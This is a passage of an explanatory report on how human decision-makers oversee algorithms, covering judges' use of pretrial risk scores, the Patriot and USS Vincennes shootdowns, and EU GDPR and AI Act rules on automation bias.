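If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake and the judge takes the blame. If the person commits a crime after paying bail, the judge at least appears to have been right to be strict. If the person cannot pay and stays in jail, nobody can tell whether they would have committed a crime if released. A judge who cares only about reputation therefore has a reason to be too strict.

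Let $p_m$ be the probability of misconduct after release without bail, and $B$ the blame the judge would then face. Let $p_d$ be the probability that a defendant who must post bail stays in jail, and $J$ the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. In Albright's model, the judge demands money bail if

$$p_d J < p_m B.$$

Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge would receive 10 units of blame for it. Release then has an expected loss of 1.5. If bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and jail counts as a loss of 2 units, bail has an expected loss of 1, so the judge demands bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to that recommendation, which might reduce the blame to 6 units. Release now has an expected loss of 0.9, so the judge chooses it, although the defendant's risk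 has not changed.

Kentucky's June 2011 law made it possible to test how recommendations influence judges, because it added a recommendation without changing how the risk level was calculated. If recommendations only inform judges, adding one to a risk level they already know should not change their decisions. If recommendations also reduce the blame judges face, judges should become more lenient in low- and moderate-risk cases but not in high-risk ones, for which the law recommended nothing.

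Albright compared these groups in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Relative to high-risk cases, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases, from a starting rate of 31%. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

Some of this increase could have come from judges who had not previously asked about the risk level. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases, and adjusts for the rest. After that adjustment, the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk line. This is about one more defendant in 20, which Albright describes as an increase of 30–40% because the starting rate was only 16%.

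The most obvious cases are better evidence against the theory that risk scores change decisions by informing judges. When a defendant had no risk points and faced only a minor charge, the label "low risk" gave the judge almost no new information. Yet the share of these defendants released without money bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

These results show that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them, but they don't show that it did so by reducing blame. Judges may have followed it because it came from the legislature, or because following it was easier than giving a reason for departing from it. The current abstract of Albright's paper describes the results more broadly, as consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions".

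Elections also provide evidence about how blame affects judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Students in the flight simulator made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy, but voters mostly hear about one type of judicial error, releasing a defendant who then commits a crime.

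### The outcomes nobody sees

If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released. This missing information protects strict judges from blame and makes their overrides hard to evaluate. Researchers call this a selection problem, because they see outcomes only for the people judges released.

Researchers cannot assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because judges may have released those who seemed safest for reasons the score does not include. Albright avoids this problem by studying judges' decisions, which are recorded for every defendant, rather than defendants' later behaviour. Albright's results therefore cannot show whether the more lenient decisions were better.

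Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. This avoids penalising judges for preferring to release more or fewer people than the algorithm recommends, because any difference in misconduct comes only from which defendants are released.

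The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges, whom the court's shift system assigned to defendants more or less by chance. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different scores. The estimates depend on the trend continuing in a straight line, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

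### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The version published in 2025 reports the same main result.

The claim about random choice is the least certain of these. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The comparison behind it is also sensitive to small errors. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained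 people would have missed court or faced a new arrest. That would mean the judges jailed safer people than they released. But if the 14.7% were one point too low, which is well within its margin of error, the 9% would rise to about 15%, almost the same as the rate among released defendants. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain, with a standard error of 6 points.

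The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so an overseer can improve on a fairly good prediction. Their success does not seem to have been luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

The researchers compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode it equally often and did not differ significantly in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so one could easily stand out by chance.

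The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way. The difference between them came from how they used the other information in the report. The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. They gave less weight to warnings from court staff, for example that a defendant posed a threat to others, which did predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges named mental health, drug use and financial resources.

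The weaker judges were also 10 percentage points more likely to demand money bail, while the better judges more often imposed supervision or conditions about drugs and alcohol. Angelova and colleagues treat the better judges' advantage as skill in predicting behaviour. Supervision and treatment could also have changed how defendants behaved, in which case they explain some of that advantage.

Judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard a case in which someone already on pretrial release had allegedly committed a serious violent crime, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The weaker judges accounted for the decline. The researchers regard this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that it also fits the blame theory, since a shocking crime makes leniency look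 more dangerous to a judge's reputation.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm, but every judge in their study saw its recommendations. Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the effect of giving judges a score in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, which in effect randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

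Randomisation solves part of the selection problem. A judge can make two kinds of mistake, by releasing someone without cash bail who then commits misconduct or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well anyway. The second kind is invisible. But let $s$ be the share of all arrestees who would behave well if released without cash bail, and $g$ the share whom the judge does release without it and who do behave well. The share who face cash bail unnecessarily is then $s - g$. Nobody knows $s$, but chance makes it about the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when we compare them:

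$$(s - g_{\text{score}}) - (s - g_{\text{no score}}) = g_{\text{no score}} - g_{\text{score}}.$$

Both remaining terms are in the court records, so the researchers can measure whether the score increased or reduced mistakes, although they cannot count the mistakes. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies this method to 1,891 cases. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when they did not see it and in 76% when they did. They demanded cash bail from about a quarter of arrestees either way, and the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of their decisions. The 2020 paper also reports little overall effect, with tentative signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

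The 2024 paper also finds that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judges. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, about 11 percentage points more often than judges imposed it. Since most people behave well after release, a stricter rule will usually make more mistakes if each unnecessary demand for bail counts as much as each case of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness from their mid-Atlantic comparison by holding the release rate constant, so the two results need not conflict. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than judges do and still give worse recommendations if local officials set the threshold for bail too low.

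The trial's result also depends on how its judges responded to the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the same data to simulate judges who respond differently and estimate how much this changes the effect. Where judges follow scores more closely, the benefit could be larger, or the harm greater if the recommendations are poor.

### Unequal overrides by race

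Judges who are allowed to override a risk score can do so more readily for some defendants than for others. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if that person was Black rather than White. The article credits Stevenson, but the finding appears to come from an earlier paper by Albright. The pattern resembles the selective adherence that researchers have looked for in experiments, but here it affected whether defendants had to pay to leave jail.

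Racial disparities can also grow when every judge treats defendants equally. Albright's earlier paper found that judges in counties with a larger White population responded more to the new law, so White defendants across the state benefited more. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends. Unequal treatment by judges and differences between counties call for different remedies, because training judges to treat defendants equally would not help if the gap came from judges in some counties ignoring the law.

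In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice were more often non-white than those whom judges released in line with it. The detained defendants also had longer criminal records, so this comparison does not establish discrimination. Angelova and colleagues also estimated the gap in release rates between White and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. About a third of the judges produced a smaller gap than the algorithm would have, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. A court may therefore not have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment when deciding how much freedom to give its judges.

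### When a judge has other aims

Judges could reply that they were never trying to match the score. A judge may accept a higher risk of a missed court date because the defendant is the only carer for a child or is about to lose a job. If the law allows judges to consider such circumstances, departing from the score may be a good decision even if it increases misconduct.

The reply is strongest at sentencing, where judges legitimately weigh punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation as well as risk. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to a Wisconsin judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings its maker kept secret. The state's supreme court ruled that judges could use such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits, but could not let a score determine the sentence. The ruling relies on judges to weigh the score sensibly against everything else.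 *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, found that judges in Virginia varied widely in how they used risk scores at sentencing and were divided in their attitudes to them.

The argument that judges have goals the algorithm ignores is weaker for bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have cared more about violence than about missed appointments, so the researchers repeated their analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 91%, almost the same as before. The researchers also analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in case judges were deliberately lenient towards one group. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

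These tests rule out some other aims, but not those missing from court records, such as protecting a defendant's job. To detect such an aim, researchers would need to know what the judge knew. A trial in four Utah counties comes close, because judges there decide from written files. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers could see everything the judges saw. They could therefore check whether a judge who released one risky parent with young children also released others in the same position.

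A court could test whether a judge's decisions reflect a stable aim by giving the judge the same anonymised file twice, several months apart. A judge who values keeping families together should reach the same decision both times, while one reacting to last week's headlines may not. Consistency would be good evidence of an aim, but that aim could be avoiding blame. To detect that, the court could ask judges to record their reasons before anyone knows the outcome, and compare those reasons with the same judges' decisions in the weeks before an election.

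## Air-defence crews under time pressure

An air-defence crew that doubts a radar track may have only a minute to decide and may die if it wrongly holds fire, whereas a judge who doubts a risk score has time to reread the file. In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that they believed was descending towards them, although their system had recorded it climbing.

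### A Tornado classified as a missile

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software can assign each one an identity. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out threatening targets and the crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the battery fires at any target that meets set conditions unless someone stops it.

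Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. When it began to descend, a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide and complied with the rules for self-defence.

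The software identified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

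The crew had little information to check the symbol against. MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons, which do not show how narrowly a target met the criteria. A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, which does not mean that the computer fired by itself.

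The inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have led to the loss of the radar and their lives. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado, although other safeguards might have prevented it. This gives too little weight to the training, since a crew trained differently might have waited for part of the minute.

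Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who saw "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot operators. That fairly describes what the training encouraged, but this crew's error hardly counts as automation bias, because they had almost no way to find contrary evidence within a minute.

In early April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time, the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Breaking Defense, a news outlet, reports that the Army had by then introduced safety measures to put people firmly in control. The reason these measures failed is unclear. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, published only a summary of its inquiry into Patriot, which does not describe what the crew saw or did before firing.

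### Nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The Board considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

In Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an allied aircraft in only about one in 20,000 friendly flights. But they engaged only nine real targets, so the two mistakes made up 18% of all engagements. That rate led an Army general to ask the US Army Research Laboratory to assess the crews' performance. If the enemy had fired 2,000 missiles, with the same number of friendly flights and mistakes, only about 0.1% of engagements would have been mistakes. A crew trained for an attack that heavy could reasonably trust a missile symbol far more than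 a crew in Iraq should have.

All nine engagements of real missiles were successful or probably successful, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The Army's reliance on automation was therefore effective against the threat it was designed for. On these figures, however, the only target that a Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, an aircraft.

The lack of an IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted form of IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply, a missing reply does little to distinguish them from enemies, and crews need to know this before they encounter one.

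The Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. More control alone would not have been enough. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he attributes the two losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained by the Army's standards, so Hawley and the Army evidently disagreed about what counts as adequate training.

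*Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on the gap between the developers and users of military software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. The same explanation fits the broad missile criteria of 2003, which took too little account of where crews would use them. A more vigilant crew could have compensated for only part of that mistake.

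### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner, killing about 290 people.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar with computers that track targets and guide missiles, had recorded the whole flight. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared this recording with the crew's testimony.

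| Airliner's distance from the ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet; 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling; 7,800 feet |
| Missile impact, 8 nautical miles | 13,500 feet | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

Some of the low altitude figures may be memories from after the impact, when the airliner was falling. That possibility cannot explain the spoken reports of a descent, which according to the investigation began 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire.

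The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an F-14 fighter. An operator sent an IFF query and briefly received a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment kept checking the area around the airport until someone adjusted it by hand. The main Aegis records contain only the code that air traffic controllers had given the airliner. A crew member nevertheless labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the ship's large screens, where colleagues could easily have thought the system had made the identification.

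Captain Will Rogers had intended to engage the aircraft at 20 nautical miles, but he held fire at that distance. One officer jumped up and told him that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings, but the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Its silence was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, as in the Tornado case.

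An officer on the air-defence team then began to report that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, although his own console would have shown the opposite. Near the end he was shouting. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, and later explained that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. His mistake was therefore to trust his colleagues too much instead of checking the machine data, which were correct.

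### Why correct data did not help

A psychiatrist and a physiologist who assisted the investigation suggested that the officer's misreading could have been "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure what is happening may reject information that does not fit, or perceive it as something that does. The officer believed he was watching an F-14 that had ignored warnings and was approaching to attack, and a descent would fit that belief.

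He had reasons for it. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. But those figures covered only aircraft that had seemed worth challenging. The region's Oman control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week, so an aircraft on a commercial route could easily be an airliner.

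The crew was also under severe pressure. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at high speed threw books and equipment to the floor. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes the investigation's view that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The gunfight also competed with the radar readings for the crew's attention, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account.

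Design and organisation made these errors harder to correct. The large screens did not show altitude in real time, so crew members had to read it as a number on a smaller display and work out whether it was rising. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, leaving a less experienced officer to fill the usual position. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, thought this had removed a second check on the reports.

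A mix-up between tracks could also explain some of the wrong readings. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474 and then changed it to 4131. The old number briefly belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away that was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 385. An operator who entered the old number would have seen accurate data about the wrong aircraft. However, the evidence for this is weak, because the recordings show only one operator selecting the old number, for five seconds. The evidence for scenario fulfilment is also inconclusive, because nobody could measure what the officer perceived.

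The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. Members of his crew had identified it as a commercial flight. The Sides was not in the gunfight, which supports the view that stress contributed to the error on the Vincennes. But the airliner was also not heading for the Sides, so the frigate's captain had less reason to suspect an attack.

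Officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have settled whether the aircraft was a threat, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the ship's system.

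Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's climb and IFF code, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian, as Kahn and colleagues write that it did. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever presented Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. A crew that read the climb and the code correctly would still have had to decide what the aircraft was. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and commercial routes.

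### Army and Navy approaches

Pressure evidently does not always make people rely more on machines, and the laboratory experiments on time limits also had mixed results. The Patriot crew in Kuwait and the crew of the Vincennes both acted on the threat they expected. Only the Patriot crew followed its system, which had confirmed the danger the crew had trained for. On the Vincennes, the altitude reading conflicted with what members of the crew already believed.

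Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations also influence which error people are likely to make. Patriot and Aegis have similar modes, including one in which the system can fire without human action, but the Army and Navy organise the work differently.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Use of automation | 2002 guidance makes automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help to identify a target, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
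| Training | Critics said that it stressed rote drills over judgement | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction |
| Responsibility | Crews learned to trust the system | The manual stresses the duties of the people on watch |

They conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions and the Navy favoured human ones, and that neither approach prevents all accidents. The Vincennes case supports the second conclusion. The Navy had several people interpreting the data, but nobody checked a false report as it passed from one to another. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, and the investigation could not establish whether they had concluded this independently. Skitka's student pairs likewise made as many errors as students working alone.

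The case is a weaker test of Navy training because the manual that Kahn and colleagues cite appeared three years after the Vincennes incident. The manual may reflect lessons from that incident, so it cannot show what the crew had learned. Under the manual, crews should also assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF response. A Navy crew that did so could have made the same mistake about the Tornado as the Army crew did.

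Three shootdowns cannot show which service's approach is safer. They involved different targets, equipment and wars, and researchers studied them because they went wrong. A fair comparison would also count the times when crews under similar pressure correctly held fire, or fired and saved themselves.

The investigations point to different remedies. Patriot crews needed narrower missile criteria, a wider view of the airspace and practice with false alarms. For the Vincennes, Crowe recommended a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm important reports, especially just before a decision to fire. Confirming a report might take only a glance at a screen, so it could work even when there is no time for a second full review.

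### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

Training might also help by giving people a more accurate idea of what automation can do. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also worked on the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a hypothetical military task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

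People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI could therefore lead people who would have rejected its advice to rely on it too much instead. But the researchers did not assign people's knowledge at random, so it may not have caused these differences.

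The participants were members of the public, and a wrong choice put them in no danger. Future US Army officers who did a similar task were better calibrated to AI's strengths and risks than civilians of similar age and education, but they too were answering a survey. General knowledge of AI is also different from knowing how often a particular IFF system fails or which missiles an enemy has. The Patriot crew lacked that specific knowledge, while the Vincennes officers had an accurate altitude reading on their consoles and did not use it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what either crew would have done with more education about AI.

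## European Union rules on human oversight

The European Union also uses education about AI to address poor oversight. Its AI Act requires that people who oversee certain systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that a computer makes alone but does not address the overseer's state of mind.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

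Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

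Under Article 22, human review after a decision is a safeguard for the person concerned, but review beforehand can take the decision outside the rule because it is no longer fully automated. This gives a bank a reason to have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, whether or not the employee looks at the file.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders.

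A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the commissioner to court.

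In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score from the credit agency SCHUFA is too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", so calculating it was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people in OQ's position would be left without an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

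Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling requires the scoring agency, as well as the lender, to comply with Article 22. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorises such scoring.

A bank can no longer assume that a credit refusal falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR just because an employee signs it. Whether the article applies depends on how strongly the score influences the result. A Polish job-centre profile might well have met this test, since clerks almost never changed it. But the CJEU did not say how much influence is enough. It also stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection when three separate parties are involved, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores.

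Like any agreement rate, the test is also a poor measure of the quality of the review. The ruling protects people against decisions that a score effectively determines, but it does not set out what a bank would have to change to make its staff's review worthwhile.

### The AI Act's division of labour

The AI Act covers the overseer in more detail. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI used as a safety component of products such as machinery. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

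*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides responsibility for oversight. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on its output. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, such as the bank or hospital that uses the system, to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

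| Cause of poor oversight | What Articles 14 and 26(2) require |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of it |
| Algorithm aversion, anchoring, selective adherence | Nothing specific |
| Too little skill | The deployer must choose competent, trained people |
| No power to override | The deployer must give overseers authority |
| High caseloads, targets for speed, time pressure | Nothing specific, though "necessary support" might cover them |

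The last row, on support, matters most for cases like Cigna's. A medical director is competent, trained and formally free to disagree, but can't make use of any of this in 1.2 seconds. A regulator would have to argue that support includes enough time to review a case.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products, Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The delay covers most of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so courts will not be able to interpret the oversight rules for some time.

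### Who controls the causes of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and the AI Act's legislative history does not explain why it mentions only automation bias. During the negotiations, the European Parliament cited experiments on over-reliance and warned that a human in the loop cannot always correct a system. Parliament called for safe design and training to overcome automation bias, but the final text provides only for awareness of it.

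Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the provider controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person handles, what training they get and whether they answer for the outcome. Tiredness also contributes to the bias, and a provider can do little about it from a distance. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26(2) should be read as obliging deployers to enable awareness too, as far as they control the causes. They call this reading plausible, but Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

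A provider might also try to meet its duty just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. This would probably achieve little, since even training about over-reliance did not reduce omission errors in the flight-simulator experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that such a notice should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

A stronger warning could cause the opposite error. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias has a reason to make overseers doubt the system, for instance by displaying messages saying its results may be wrong. If overseers then reject correct outputs, the harm falls on the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they prefer human errors to letting decisions shift to machines. That choice may be defensible, but it is poorly suited to settings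 where people already ignore good advice, as most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

The awareness duty can also cease to apply. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed field such as education or credit does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, and the provider assesses this itself. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias could make that review fail, but Article 14 no longer applies once the provider has classified the system as not high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before they use this exception.

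### Why a breach is hard to prove

A provider that breaks the rule risks a substantial fine, but a regulator would first have to show that the provider had failed to enable awareness. Awareness is a state of mind, and the most obvious sign of its absence would be automation bias. A single wrong decision rarely proves such bias. Researchers establish it through experiments with many decisions, and repeating a workplace's decisions under controlled conditions would be slow and expensive.

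The regulator may also not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider considers a recruitment system unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. An overseer could still reasonably call it fair, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law also does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold, so it would be hard to say whether accepting the result was an error.

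Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is currently the only practical form of proof. An expert could examine what the overseers learned about automation bias and the time stamps of their decisions. Time stamps can show that a decision was made too quickly for anyone to have read the file, but the cause is then probably workload rather than the automation bias mentioned in Article 14.

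The deployer's duties under Article 26(2) should be easier to enforce, because a regulator would not need to prove that anyone was biased. It could check staff records for an overseer's training and internal rules for their authority to override. This is a good reason to rely more on these duties, even though the mention of automation bias attracts more attention.

Industry standards could supply some of the missing detail. Standards bodies are writing technical specifications for the AI Act, and Laux and Ruschemeier want these to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers and deployers would then have to keep up with evidence on all relevant biases, including algorithm aversion. The strictest standard would require testing each oversight arrangement, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect lawmakers to find this too costly. A checklist reviewed by psychologists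 would be cheaper but could not show whether the overseers catch errors.

Compliance with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision counts as automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA ruling, a bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score could still be making automated decisions, even if its overseers are trained and understand automation bias well.

### Working conditions, audits and planted errors

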